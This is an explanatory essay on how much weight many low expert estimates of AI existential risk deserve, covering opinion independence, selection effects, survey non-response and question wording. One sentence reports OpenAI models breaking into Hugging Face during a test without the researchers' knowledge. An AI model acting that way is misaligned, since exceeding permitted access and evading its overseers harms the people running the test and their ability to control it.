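# How much weight many low estimates of AI risk carry when the researchers who give them are not independent

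## The argument from many low estimates, and the two objections to it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the technology could end in catastrophe. Many have given a *risk estimate*, often called p(doom), which is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who thinks it is effectively zero. Most researchers give estimates much closer to LeCun's. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed them in December 2024, the median answer was 10%, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

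A few people are close to certain of catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers, lists the estimate of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as above 95%. Critics often reply that a great many researchers know this technology and think the danger is low, so the pessimist has probably made a mistake. The strength of that argument depends on how those researchers formed their opinions and how they became researchers.

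### The argument

Call someone whose risk estimate is about 95% or higher a *near-certain pessimist*, and an estimate under 10% a *benign estimate*. The head count then becomes a short argument:

- **P1:** Many informed researchers give benign estimates.
- **P2:** The opinion of an informed person is evidence about the matter.
- **Conclusion:** A near-certain pessimist who learns of these estimates should lower her own.

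The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, traces this pattern of argument back to Plato's *Laws*, where the widespread belief in God serves as a reason to think that God exists. Kelly gives two grounds for something like P2. The first is that other people may have evidence that one lacks, and their beliefs give indirect access to it. The second is that anyone can misread evidence, so even when everyone has the same evidence, other people's readings are a check on one's own. If a person's neighbours do the same sum and get a different answer, she has evidence that she may have made a mistake, even though she had all the figures. The second ground matters most here, because near-certain pessimists have usually read the arguments and do not think the optimists have a better one they haven't shared.

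Philosophers disagree about how far P2 applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Equal Weight View as holding that two equally competent people with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 should both move to 0.5. Kelly objects with a case in which the evidence supports only 0.3, but one person misreads it as supporting 0.7 and another as supporting 0.9. If they split the difference, they settle on 0.8, which is contrary to both the evidence and common sense. He concludes that the original evidence must keep some weight. The Right Reasons View goes further and holds that discovering a disagreement should not change anyone's belief. This implies that a person could rightly hold her belief even if every equal and every superior rejected it, which many philosophers find unacceptable. The argument above requires only that the pessimist move somewhat, so it works on all of these views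 except the Right Reasons View.

P1 is shakier than it looks. Half the researchers in the December 2024 survey gave 10% or more, so benign estimates are common without being a consensus. The essayist Richard Hanania thinks that outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, and that on this question the experts plainly do not. "Informed" is open to dispute as well. Of the 111 AI experts whom Field surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. It is a basic idea in AI safety, that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents knew such ideas least. (The most concerned, for their part, were slightly less at home in practical machine learning.)

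The estimates may also measure different things. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book claims that everyone dies *if* someone builds superhuman AI with present methods, while AI Impacts asked researchers for the unconditional probability of catastrophe. Someone who is 95% sure of the book's claim, sees a 50% chance that anyone builds such a system, and sees no other route to disaster would give AI Impacts an answer of about 48%. One reader commenting under Hanania's article suspects that some optimistic forecasts already include the chance that governments will ban or curb the technology. A low estimate reached that way doesn't imply that the risk is low without a ban. In the rest of the argument, the pessimist's 95% is her unconditional probability of catastrophe.

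### Odds, likelihood ratios and a hundred opinions

How far the pessimist should move is easier to calculate with odds than with probabilities. The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A risk estimate of 95% is odds of 19 to 1, because 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. A *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The updated odds are the original odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

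new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the pessimist hears one low estimate, and that such an estimate is 1.5 times as probable if AI will not cause a catastrophe as it is if AI will. That is weak evidence, about as much as one might expect from an intelligent person's opinion on an unprecedented event. Dividing her 19 to 1 odds of catastrophe by 1.5 gives about 12.7 to 1. A probability equals the odds divided by the odds plus one, so hers falls from 95% to 92.7%. That drop of a little over two points seems reasonable.

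Now let her hear more people, each with the same ratio, and keep dividing.

| Benign estimates heard | Odds of catastrophe | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 12.7 to 1 | 92.7% |
| 2 | 8.4 to 1 | 89.4% |
| 8 | 0.74 to 1 | 43% |
| 20 | 0.006 to 1 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 1 to 21 quadrillion | practically zero |

Eight mild opinions move her past even odds, and a hundred leave her more certain that AI is safe than anyone could reasonably be about such a question. A hundred is a modest number, since AI Impacts analysed 1,580 answers. By the same calculation, a hundred people with a mild hunch that catastrophe is coming would put it beyond all doubt. The calculation is wrong somewhere, but not necessarily in the figure of 1.5, because a ratio of 1.1 gives equally absurd results once there are hundreds of opinions.

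### When many voices repeat one

The mistake is the repeated multiplication, which is valid only if the opinions are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once you know the truth, learning one opinion doesn't help you predict another.

For example, suppose ten newspapers report that a minister has resigned. Ten reporters may each have called a different official, or all ten papers may have reprinted one news agency's report. Now suppose the minister has not resigned, so the first paper's story is false. If the reporters worked separately, that error is little evidence of what the second paper printed. If both papers reprinted the agency's report, the second must have the same false story.

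Suppose a newspaper report that the minister has resigned is nine times as likely if he has resigned as if he has not. If ten papers inquire separately and all report it, their combined ratio is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. If nine of them simply reprint the first paper's story, the combined ratio is only 9. Once the first paper has run the story, the others would run it whether or not it was true, so each of them has a ratio of 1. In general, the ratio to multiply by is the one a new opinion has *given the opinions already counted*. For a paper that sometimes checks what it reprints, that ratio lies between 1 and 9.

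Agreement among reporters is a problem only when they would have agreed even if the story were false. Careful reporters agree because they have all found out the same fact, and that kind of agreement makes it valuable to have many of them.

Philosophers have mostly taken for granted that additional opinions carry weight only if they are independent. Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* quotes Adam Elga, who calls the requirement of independence "completely uncontroversial", and Kelly, who writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Jennifer Lackey disagrees, arguing that someone who knowingly relies on another person's view has usually checked something. In Barnett's own example, the opinions are not independent even though nobody copies anybody. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that is right nine times in ten. One woman judges by the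 movements of the head, which is just as reliable. If the millions call a bird male and she calls it female, an onlooker should not be 99.9999% confident that it is male, because the millions all use the same method and are all wrong when it fails.

The first objection is that AI researchers may be in the chicken-sexers' position. They may share teachers, textbooks, close colleagues and a sense of which worries are respectable. If a shared assumption makes the danger look smaller than it is, it misleads all of them, and a thousand low estimates are hardly better evidence than ten. Researchers could share this error and still be reasoning sensibly. In another of Kelly's cases, a man frames a butler so skilfully that the whole public reasonably believes the butler is guilty. The man who planted the evidence rightly gives their agreement no weight.

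Language models are an extreme example of estimates that are not independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the survey question. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. Hardly anyone would count these as 241 independent opinions. The models learned from heavily overlapping text, which explains their agreement at least as well as 241 separate judgements would.

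Those who use the head count sometimes apply this discount to the arguments for doom. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, an online post that cites expert surveys and the prediction market Manifold against the pessimists, treats most of the weak arguments for doom as rewordings of one another and counts them together as one bit of evidence, a likelihood ratio of 2. That doubles the odds from about 0.15 to 0.30, which raises the market's estimate from 13% to 23%. (The post has 30%, probably from reading the odds as a probability.) The discount seems fair, but it should then apply to the experts' estimates too.

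In the hundred-opinion example, the pessimist's estimate would be 92.7% if the opinions were completely dependent and practically zero if they were completely independent. Where it should fall between the two depends on the *effective number of voices*, the number of fully independent opinions that would be as informative as the dependent ones she has.

### Who becomes a researcher

The second objection applies even if every researcher reached her estimate independently. *Capabilities work* is research meant to make AI systems more able, as distinct from research meant to make them safe. A student who thinks this work will probably kill everyone has a strong reason to do something else, while one who expects it to cure diseases has a reason to join. A survey of the people who joined may therefore find mostly optimists, even if everyone competent to judge, inside the field and out, is evenly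 divided. Distortions like this, where something related to people's opinions affects who gets observed, are called *selection effects*.

To see the filter's effect, the pessimist should ask how much more probable the observed balance of opinion is if AI is safe than if it is dangerous. If optimists would fill the field either way, this likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the balance gives her little evidence, however many people it includes. John Stuart Mill, whom Kelly quotes, granted a widely held opinion a certain presumption of truth until someone could identify "some other real or possible cause for its prevalence". Both objections propose such a cause, but they need evidence that it operates among AI researchers.

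The composition of a group can greatly change its estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an evening event about AI risk at Harvard University, where the audience's median answer beforehand was in the 40% to 60% band. The AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. People who attend an event on AI risk are presumably more worried about it than most, but the questions were worded differently and AI progressed for more than two years between the surveys, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to selection.

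Evidence from within AI is harder to interpret. Field asked how strongly experts agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry staff 3.57. Some people may have gone into safety work because they were already worried, or they may have become worried through the work, and averages from a single point in time can't be used to distinguish the two. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

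### Worried estimates count too

An alarming estimate, like a low one, can be evidence against the pessimist's near-certainty. A researcher who puts the risk at 25% counts as worried in any public debate, but the pessimist, at 95%, gives odds 57 times as high (19 to 1 rather than 1 to 3). If the published arguments supported 95%, competent readers should arrive at estimates near 95% more often than near 25%. Finding a researcher at 25% is therefore some reason to think the arguments support a lower figure. On the Equal Weight View, she and the pessimist would both move to 60%.

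This holds when both have looked at roughly the same evidence. Suppose instead that the researcher started at 1%, and that experiments nobody else has seen brought her up to 25%. Her odds have risen from 1:99 to 1:3, so the experiments have a likelihood ratio of 33 in favour of catastrophe, and a pessimist who had not counted them should become more confident that catastrophe will happen. Staff with access to unpublished results might be in this position. Most people who answer surveys seem unlikely to be, since the main arguments about AI risk are in print.

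A pessimist would therefore count many of the best-known people warning about AI, along with the optimists, as giving low estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46% and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, at 20%, with the warning that people define "doom" differently. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade not unreasonable. The risk over a longer period would be at least as high.

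These estimates also weaken the second objection. The tendency of frightened people to stay out of capabilities work doesn't easily explain why people who are plainly frightened so often give estimates far below 95%. Even the Harvard audience, who chose to attend because the danger interested them, put the risk at around 50%. The first objection still applies to these estimates, because worried people also share teachers and friends.

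Working out how much weight the number of low estimates deserves takes four steps, and their order matters. The first is to collect the estimates and check who answered. The second is to ask whether the opinions depend on one another and how many independent opinions they amount to. The third is to correct for who entered the field, who left and who speaks up. Only then is it safe to multiply the pessimist's odds to account for the estimates.

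## Collecting the estimates and checking who answered

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. They don't fit very well with the usual claim that most researchers give low estimates. Portfolio reports that 51% of the researchers gave a risk estimate of 10% or more, so low estimates were just short of a majority. About 26% gave 25% or more.

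The median answer to the main version of the question was 10%, so at least half of the researchers answered 10% or less. Researchers with benign estimates are a majority if an answer of exactly 10% counts as benign, and a minority otherwise.

For a pessimist who puts the risk at 95%, it matters more how many researchers gave an estimate close to hers. The published figures limit how many can have answered 95% or more. The mean was 18.2% across 1,489 answers to all versions of the question. Suppose each of these people had given the lowest number that fits the percentages above: 0% for the 49 in every hundred who were below 10%, 10% for the next 25, and 25% for the top 26. The mean would then be 9%, which is 9.2 points below the actual mean. Each person in a hundred who moves from 25% to 95% raises the mean by 0.7 points. So at most 13 researchers in a hundred can have answered 95% or more,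 and the real share is smaller unless everybody else gave the lowest figure possible. Slightly less than half of the researchers put the risk below 10%, but 74% put it below 25% and at least 87% gave a lower estimate than hers.

News reports often mention that the median has doubled. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 5% on the main question among 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so if the middle of the group lies on the border between those who say 5% and those who say 10%, a small shift in opinion moves the median from one to the other. It was already close to that border in 2023, when between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question, according to the journal version of the paper (Grace, Sandkühler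 and Stewart). Researchers do seem to have become more worried between the two surveys, but by less than the doubling suggests.

The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Since then, OpenAI's models have broken into the company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, that incident and similar ones brought the fears of the "doomers" to a wide public in the summer of 2026. Some of the surveyed researchers have presumably changed their estimates, so a pessimist who updates on the survey today is updating on what those researchers thought before these incidents.

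### Who could answer, and what they were answering

AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers qualified by publishing on any AI topic and did not need to know about catastrophic risk. The main question was how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no end date.

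In February 2026, people at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and the study of extinction risks, answered a similar question about the period up to 2100. The published figures cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers.

| Group | Who could take part | Period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | No limit | 5% | 16.2% |
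| AI researchers, December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | No limit | 10% | 18.3% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Attendees of the summit | Before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

A shorter period can only lower a probability, so researchers and safety leaders may disagree more than the table suggests. Some of the difference may come from the 14 months between the two surveys. The safety leaders were also a selected group, much like the Harvard audience. Even so, at least half of them put the risk at 25% or less, which counts against near-certainty in the same way as other worried people's estimates do.

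The Forecasting Research Institute runs a third kind of survey. It asks a panel of AI experts, forecasters with good track records and members of the public specific questions, and scores their accuracy as the answers become known. According to Insider.gr, the institute asked the panel in late spring 2026 for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. AI Impacts asked about a different event, which includes a permanent takeover in which nobody dies but excludes an engineered plague that kills a billion people if the survivors rebuild. The reverse is true of the panel's question. Either probability could therefore be higher, and a gap between them doesn't necessarily mean the respondents disagree.

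Some of the panel's forecasts are also conditional, like the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts give a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040.

Expectations about the speed of AI progress affect estimates for any question with an end date. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' claims about imminent superintelligence. An expert who thinks that dangerous systems are 80 years away will give a low risk for this century even if she expects those systems to kill everyone when they arrive. Her low estimate is therefore no evidence against the pessimist's view of what such systems would do.

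The panel also shows how much a median can hide. Murphy and her colleagues found that about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous open problems in mathematics) by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that a quarter of the experts were at about 81% or above and another quarter at about 30% or below, so few of them would have given 60% as their own view. A median risk estimate of 10% needs the same caution when a quarter of the group is at 25% or higher.

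### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023 AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question, chosen at random. The median answer was 5% for the main version and for a version limited to the next 100 years, but 10% for a version about human *inability to control* future advanced AI systems. The loss-of-control figure should be no higher than the general one, because every catastrophe that comes from losing control of advanced AI also comes from advances in AI. Since the versions were assigned at random, differences between the groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the higher figure. Perhaps describing a particular route to disaster made the disaster easier to imagine.

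The format of a question also affects the estimates. Nearly all the same researchers also divided their probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The effects ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for "extremely bad", while the mean on the main extinction question was 16.2%. The five-outcome question assumed that such machines will exist, which should have raised its figure, but having to divide probability among the other four outcomes as well probably lowered it by more. A writer can make the field look almost twice as worried by citing the 16.2% mean instead of the 9% mean from the same survey.

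These researchers are inconsistent on less alarming subjects too. In the 2024 survey, they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, and the automation of every occupation a 50% chance by 2098. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see why automating the remaining jobs would take another 56 years. Portfolio reports that the survey team isn't sure why the gap is so large. If the respondents had a settled model of the future, they would have given closer dates, and their estimates of catastrophe are unlikely to be much more settled.

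In a 2023 experiment, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them for probabilities in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were lower than other participants' by a factor of almost a million. If AI researchers would respond the same way, an answer of 5% might only mean "very unlikely".

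Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, replies to this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method from October 2025. She argues that someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1. It is hard to see why they would type 5, and harder still to explain the many answers of 10% and 50%. Grace also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. If people who thought more about the question came to see 5% as a careless way of saying "almost never", their estimates should be lower. Her case seems persuasive for the middle and upper part of the range, but she says it wouldn't surprise her if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent.

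Grace also admits that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction. AI Impacts added "permanent and severe disempowerment" to include outcomes practically equivalent to the end of humanity, and some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction. Grace takes this as some evidence that extinction makes up a small part of the total. This matters when comparing the respondents with Yudkowsky, who forecasts that everyone dies. A researcher at 10% might put 2% on everyone dying and 8% on some permanent tyranny run by or through machines, and would then be further from Yudkowsky than you would think from the 10% alone.

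Sometimes the published number measures something other than the probability of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported 23% as though it were the chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had predicted what *share of the panel* would say, in 2030, that such a scenario was the closest match to reality. A person could be certain that the scenario will not happen and still expect 23% of a divided panel to choose it. A commenter under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, notes that the institute corrected the wording after a critic found the error.

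Open-ended questions give a very different impression. When O'Donovan and colleagues let more than 4,000 AI researchers name their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk, Portfolio reports. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because a person can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry mostly about fake videos. But people will quote the 3% to show that researchers are calm, or the 51% to show that they are frightened.

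### The nine in ten who did not answer

*Non-response* is when people invited to a survey don't answer it. About nine in ten of those invited to the 2024 survey didn't. If 51% of those who replied gave an estimate of 10% or more, they make up about 5% of everyone invited. In principle, the true figure for the whole group could be anywhere from about 5%, if every researcher who didn't reply would have answered under 10%, to about 95%, if they all would have answered 10% or more.

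Neither extreme is believable, but one group may have been somewhat more willing to answer than the other. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer as the others, the true share at 10% or more would be 34% instead of 51%. It would be 26% if they were three times as likely to answer, and 68% if they were half as likely. A reader who commented on the 2023 results, which AI Impacts posted on a forum, thought even a twofold effect would be surprising, because the invitation presented the survey as being about progress in AI, and views about risk are only indirectly connected with wanting to answer that. He had no measurements, and said his view came from a general sense of how large such correlations usually are.

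Most of the suspicion is that worried people were more eager to answer, which inflated the risk figures. There is some reason to think so. Grace says that people in AI safety tend to know about the survey and like it, and a few have written to check that their colleagues were invited. On the other side, some researchers refuse because they dislike the whole subject. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't answered, and only 12 of the many thousands used it. Two of the 12 said that, among their reasons, they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down.

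This criticism does not help a pessimist who puts the risk near 95%. If it is right, the researchers who didn't reply are less worried than those who did, and the typical researcher's estimate is even further from 95% than the survey indicates. The pessimist would need alarmed researchers to have been less likely to reply, and there is a little evidence of that. In 2023, people who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and their median estimates of extinction or disempowerment were higher. Women responded at 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about one in ten of those invited. These differences in response could not move a median of 10% close to 95%.

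AI Impacts has taken more trouble over non-response than most. It writes to every author it can find instead of letting people pass the survey around, and it has offered $50 for an answer and sent repeated reminders. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, many of them probably before they reached that page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

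Grace works out the worst case for people who dropped out or skipped. If the missing 5% at each stage were the least worried respondents, the true medians would be the observed 47.5th and 45th percentiles, which are both still 5%. This calculation can't account for the much larger number of people who never opened the survey.

Her better evidence on that comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said it was a particular interest, which puts a rough upper limit on the share of safety specialists. She then looked only at those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", and their median was also 5%. People who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have answered the survey out of zeal for it, so zealots did not produce the result.

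This is a good reply to the charge that activists inflated the median. But it also shows that many of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the question, which is a problem for the head count. Like Field's finding about basic safety concepts, that casts doubt on the word "informed" in P2. A 5% from someone who recalls the topic coming up in conversation a few times is weak evidence. Those who have thought a little and those who have thought a lot may agree because the quick guesses are surprisingly good, or perhaps because thinking about the question doesn't move people far from the number they started with.

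Grace's defence also fits the 2023 figures better than the 2024 ones. The response rate fell from 15% to about 10%, although an analysis of 199 surveys that she cites would predict around 10% for a mailing this large, and O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. The 2024 headline is also more sensitive to who responded. In 2023 the median stayed at 5% even in her worst case. In 2024, if just over 2% of respondents were extra worried people whom a balanced sample would not have included, removing them would bring the share who gave 10% or more below half. The survey therefore cannot support a phrase as precise as "half of AI researchers", but "a large share of AI researchers" would hold even with a lot of bias in either direction.

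A better test would be for AI Impacts to offer a random group of researchers much more than $50, as Grace herself suggests. If many more people responded and the estimates stayed the same, it would be reasonable to think that those who still didn't answer are not very different either. If the estimates fell as the response rate rose, that would be a sign that the original respondents had been unusually worried.

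### The researchers the survey mostly misses

The survey's authors think it under-represents people at the frontier companies, which build the most capable AI systems. AI Impacts takes its addresses from six venues, and these companies have been publishing less and less there. A researcher who spent 2023 training a large model and published nothing about it would never have been invited. This problem is separate from non-response, and payments or reminders could not have fixed it, because she would not have been on the mailing list.

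The selection objection applies most to staff at frontier labs, since fear of AI is a much stronger reason not to train the largest models than not to publish on, say, medical imaging. The survey is weak evidence about whether these staff are unusually optimistic or differ from other researchers in other ways. AI Impacts compared industry with academia in 2023 and found a median of at least 5% in both. But "industry" includes groups such as a bank's machine-learning team, whose opinions reveal little about who goes to work at OpenAI.

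An optimist can point out that a sample with few frontier staff is harder to dismiss as a product of frontier companies' hiring. If university researchers with no stake in a particular laboratory also give a median of 10%, the low estimates can't all come from people who needed to believe their own product was safe. That seems right as far as it goes, but a pessimist can answer that a weaker selection effect may apply to everyone on the list. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys like this one may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, since people who expect little from a field tend not to make careers in it. However, a person can easily be optimistic about what AI can do without being optimistic about its safety, and Yudkowsky is an example.

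It is also unclear whether the missing staff would raise or lower the figures. Industry respondents were the less worried group in Field's survey, but several current and former company employees have publicly given estimates of 10% or more in interviews. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the organisers of those interviews recruited through their own contacts and ended up with too many members of safety teams.

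### A checklist for the next survey

New polls on AI risk appear every few months, usually with a headline percentage and little else. Two smaller ones are useful for practice. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts, whose answers Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises. The website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. A reader of either should ask:

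- Who could have taken part? The highest estimates in the Nordic poll, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at one university, Chalmers in Gothenburg. A mailing list of authors at AI conferences might have left them out, and with only 50 people, three make a visible difference.
- What event did the question describe, and by what date? The Nordic poll asked about extinction or a comparable loss of control *before 2050*. The answers should be lower than answers to a question with no end date, even from the same people.
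- Is the answer a probability? In the Cybernews poll, 30.4% of researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. That is a share of people, and "plausible" could mean a 5% chance to one of them and 60% to another.
- Did the same people answer a more cheerful question? Nearly half of the Cybernews respondents also expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Only 9.7% expected it to be extremely negative.
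- Could people decline to give a number? Some of the Nordic experts said that too little is known for an estimate. A survey that publishes only numbers loses them, and a head count then treats the field as more confident than it is.
- How many people received an invitation, how many answered, and what did the invitation tell them about the topic? Without the first of these figures, nobody can work out the response rate, and a large number of answers is no substitute for it.
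- How far apart are the answers? A median should come with the quartiles, or at least with the share of people above some high figure such as 25% or 50%.
- When did people answer? For AI, a gap of a year and a half between the fieldwork and the headline is long enough for many of them to have changed their minds.
- Whom did the list leave out from the start, and would those people have had a particular reason to think differently?

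## Deciding when a second opinion adds to the first

Lena and Omar are invented AI researchers who did their doctorates under the same supervisor. Each puts the risk of catastrophe at 2%. The pessimist hears Lena first and, using the earlier likelihood ratio of 1.5, lowers her own estimate from 95% to 92.7%. When she then hears Omar, she should lower it to 89.4% if his opinion is fully independent of Lena's, or keep it at 92.7% if his opinion adds nothing. Philosophers have proposed several tests for deciding how much she should lower her estimate.

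### Would Omar have agreed if Lena were wrong?

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, and uses likelihood ratios to work out how much an outsider who has heard the guru learns from a disciple. For Lena and Omar the calculation is as follows, where L means that Lena says 2%, O means that Omar says 2%, and the upright bar means "if".

combined ratio = [P(L | safe) ÷ P(L | catastrophe)] × [P(O | L, safe) ÷ P(O | L, catastrophe)]

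The first bracket is Lena's ratio of 1.5, and the second is Omar's. If Omar is a disciple, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so his ratio is 1, as it is for a newspaper that reprints another's story.

A follower who sometimes disagrees can be just as uninformative. Suppose Omar repeats Lena's estimate 80% of the time, whether AI is safe or dangerous. His ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. Barnett gives the extreme example of a student who rolls a die and copies his neighbour's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. If the neighbour is good at logic, this student is right most of the time, but anyone who has seen the neighbour's answer learns nothing from his. So Omar must be more likely to disagree with Lena when she is wrong than when she is right, and having disagreed with her in the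 past doesn't by itself show that he is.

Goldman describes two ways Omar's opinion can add to Lena's. Omar may have reached his view without relying on hers, for example through his own experiments. Or he may have listened to her reasons, thought of objections she had missed, and found that those objections fail. Suppose that, once Lena has said 2%, Omar has a 60% chance of saying it too if AI is safe and a 50% chance if it is dangerous. His ratio is then 1.2, and the pessimist's estimate falls from 92.7% to 91.3%.

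Often she won't know how Omar formed his opinion. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts as independent until they have a reason not to. Goldman replied that two people who work in the same field very often share some influence, so independence is a poor default. It would be an even worse default for two people from the same doctoral group.

Omar's doctorate is a reason to listen to him at all, but also a reason to expect him to agree with Lena. Goldman thinks the students of a proven expert probably have similar knowledge. He also points out that authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accepted the claims that those authorities consider fundamental.

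### Followers who vouch and followers who check

Goldman concludes that if two people's opinions are totally non-independent, an outsider who knows this should count only one of them. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, denies that this is always true. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, retell his example of a reliable local weather forecaster. If the people who repeat the forecast are sensible and know the forecaster's record, their trust is evidence that the forecaster is good, which makes the forecast more credible even if they know nothing about the weather.

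Coady's point is correct, but this kind of support has a limit. Suppose the pessimist thinks Lena is equally likely to be a careful or a careless judge. A careful judge has an 80% chance of giving a low estimate if AI is safe and a 40% chance if it is dangerous, a ratio of 2. A careless judge has a 40% chance either way, a ratio of 1. The averages are 60% and 40%, so Lena's ratio is 1.5, as before. Now suppose Omar can tell which kind of judge she is and adopts her estimate only if she is careful. His agreement raises the ratio to 2, and the pessimist's estimate falls to 90.5%. If a thousand other colleagues adopt her estimate on the same condition, the pessimist's estimate stays at 90.5%, because they can show only that she is careful.

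On these numbers, Omar also passes Goldman's test. If AI is safe, a low estimate is more likely to have come from a careful judge, so Omar is more likely to agree with Lena when she is right. Coady therefore has a good objection to the general principle, but not to the calculation behind it.

Barnett adds that the evidence comes from Omar's trust in Lena. If the pessimist already knows that Omar has watched Lena work for years and trusts her judgement, she can take that into account before he gives any estimate, and she learns nothing more when he repeats "2%".

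People who sensibly follow others can also add nothing to the evidence. Coady himself draws on economists' work on *information cascades*, in which people choose one after another and can see the earlier choices. Once the first few agree, it can be reasonable for everyone afterwards to follow them and disregard their own evidence. The hundredth person's choice then gives no evidence of what she would have concluded alone.

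Jennifer Lackey's objection is broader than Coady's. She argues that relying on someone rationally requires assessing how reliable that person is, watching for signs of error, and comparing the claim with one's own beliefs. A rational follower therefore contributes something. If a follower does none of these things, his opinion deserves little weight because he is irrational, so no special rule about dependence is needed.

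Barnett accepts that checking can add weight, but only if it could have changed the answer. Suppose a student gets five logic problems in six right, and a classmate checks her answers before copying them. If the classmate catches half of her mistakes and never changes a right answer, an answer that both give is right about 91% of the time, compared with 83% for the first student alone and 96% if both had worked independently. If the classmate checks every answer but never changes one, the figure stays at 83%. So even if Omar spent a week on Lena's argument, the pessimist needs to know how often he tells her she is wrong after that much checking.

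The chicken-sexers are a harder case for Lackey. Each of the millions can judge the bird for herself without relying on anyone, and has good reason to trust her method, but together their opinions still count as only one opinion. So a person can think for herself and still add nothing to what others have concluded.

### Agreement that was predictable

Barnett's own test covers copying, checking and the chicken-sexers. The test is whether you could predict the second opinion from the first, setting aside what the second person actually said, since everything looks predictable in hindsight. If you could predict it with certainty, the two opinions are worth no more than the first alone. The answer also depends on what you know. Someone who doesn't know that Lena and Omar shared a supervisor could reasonably give more weight to their agreement than someone who does.

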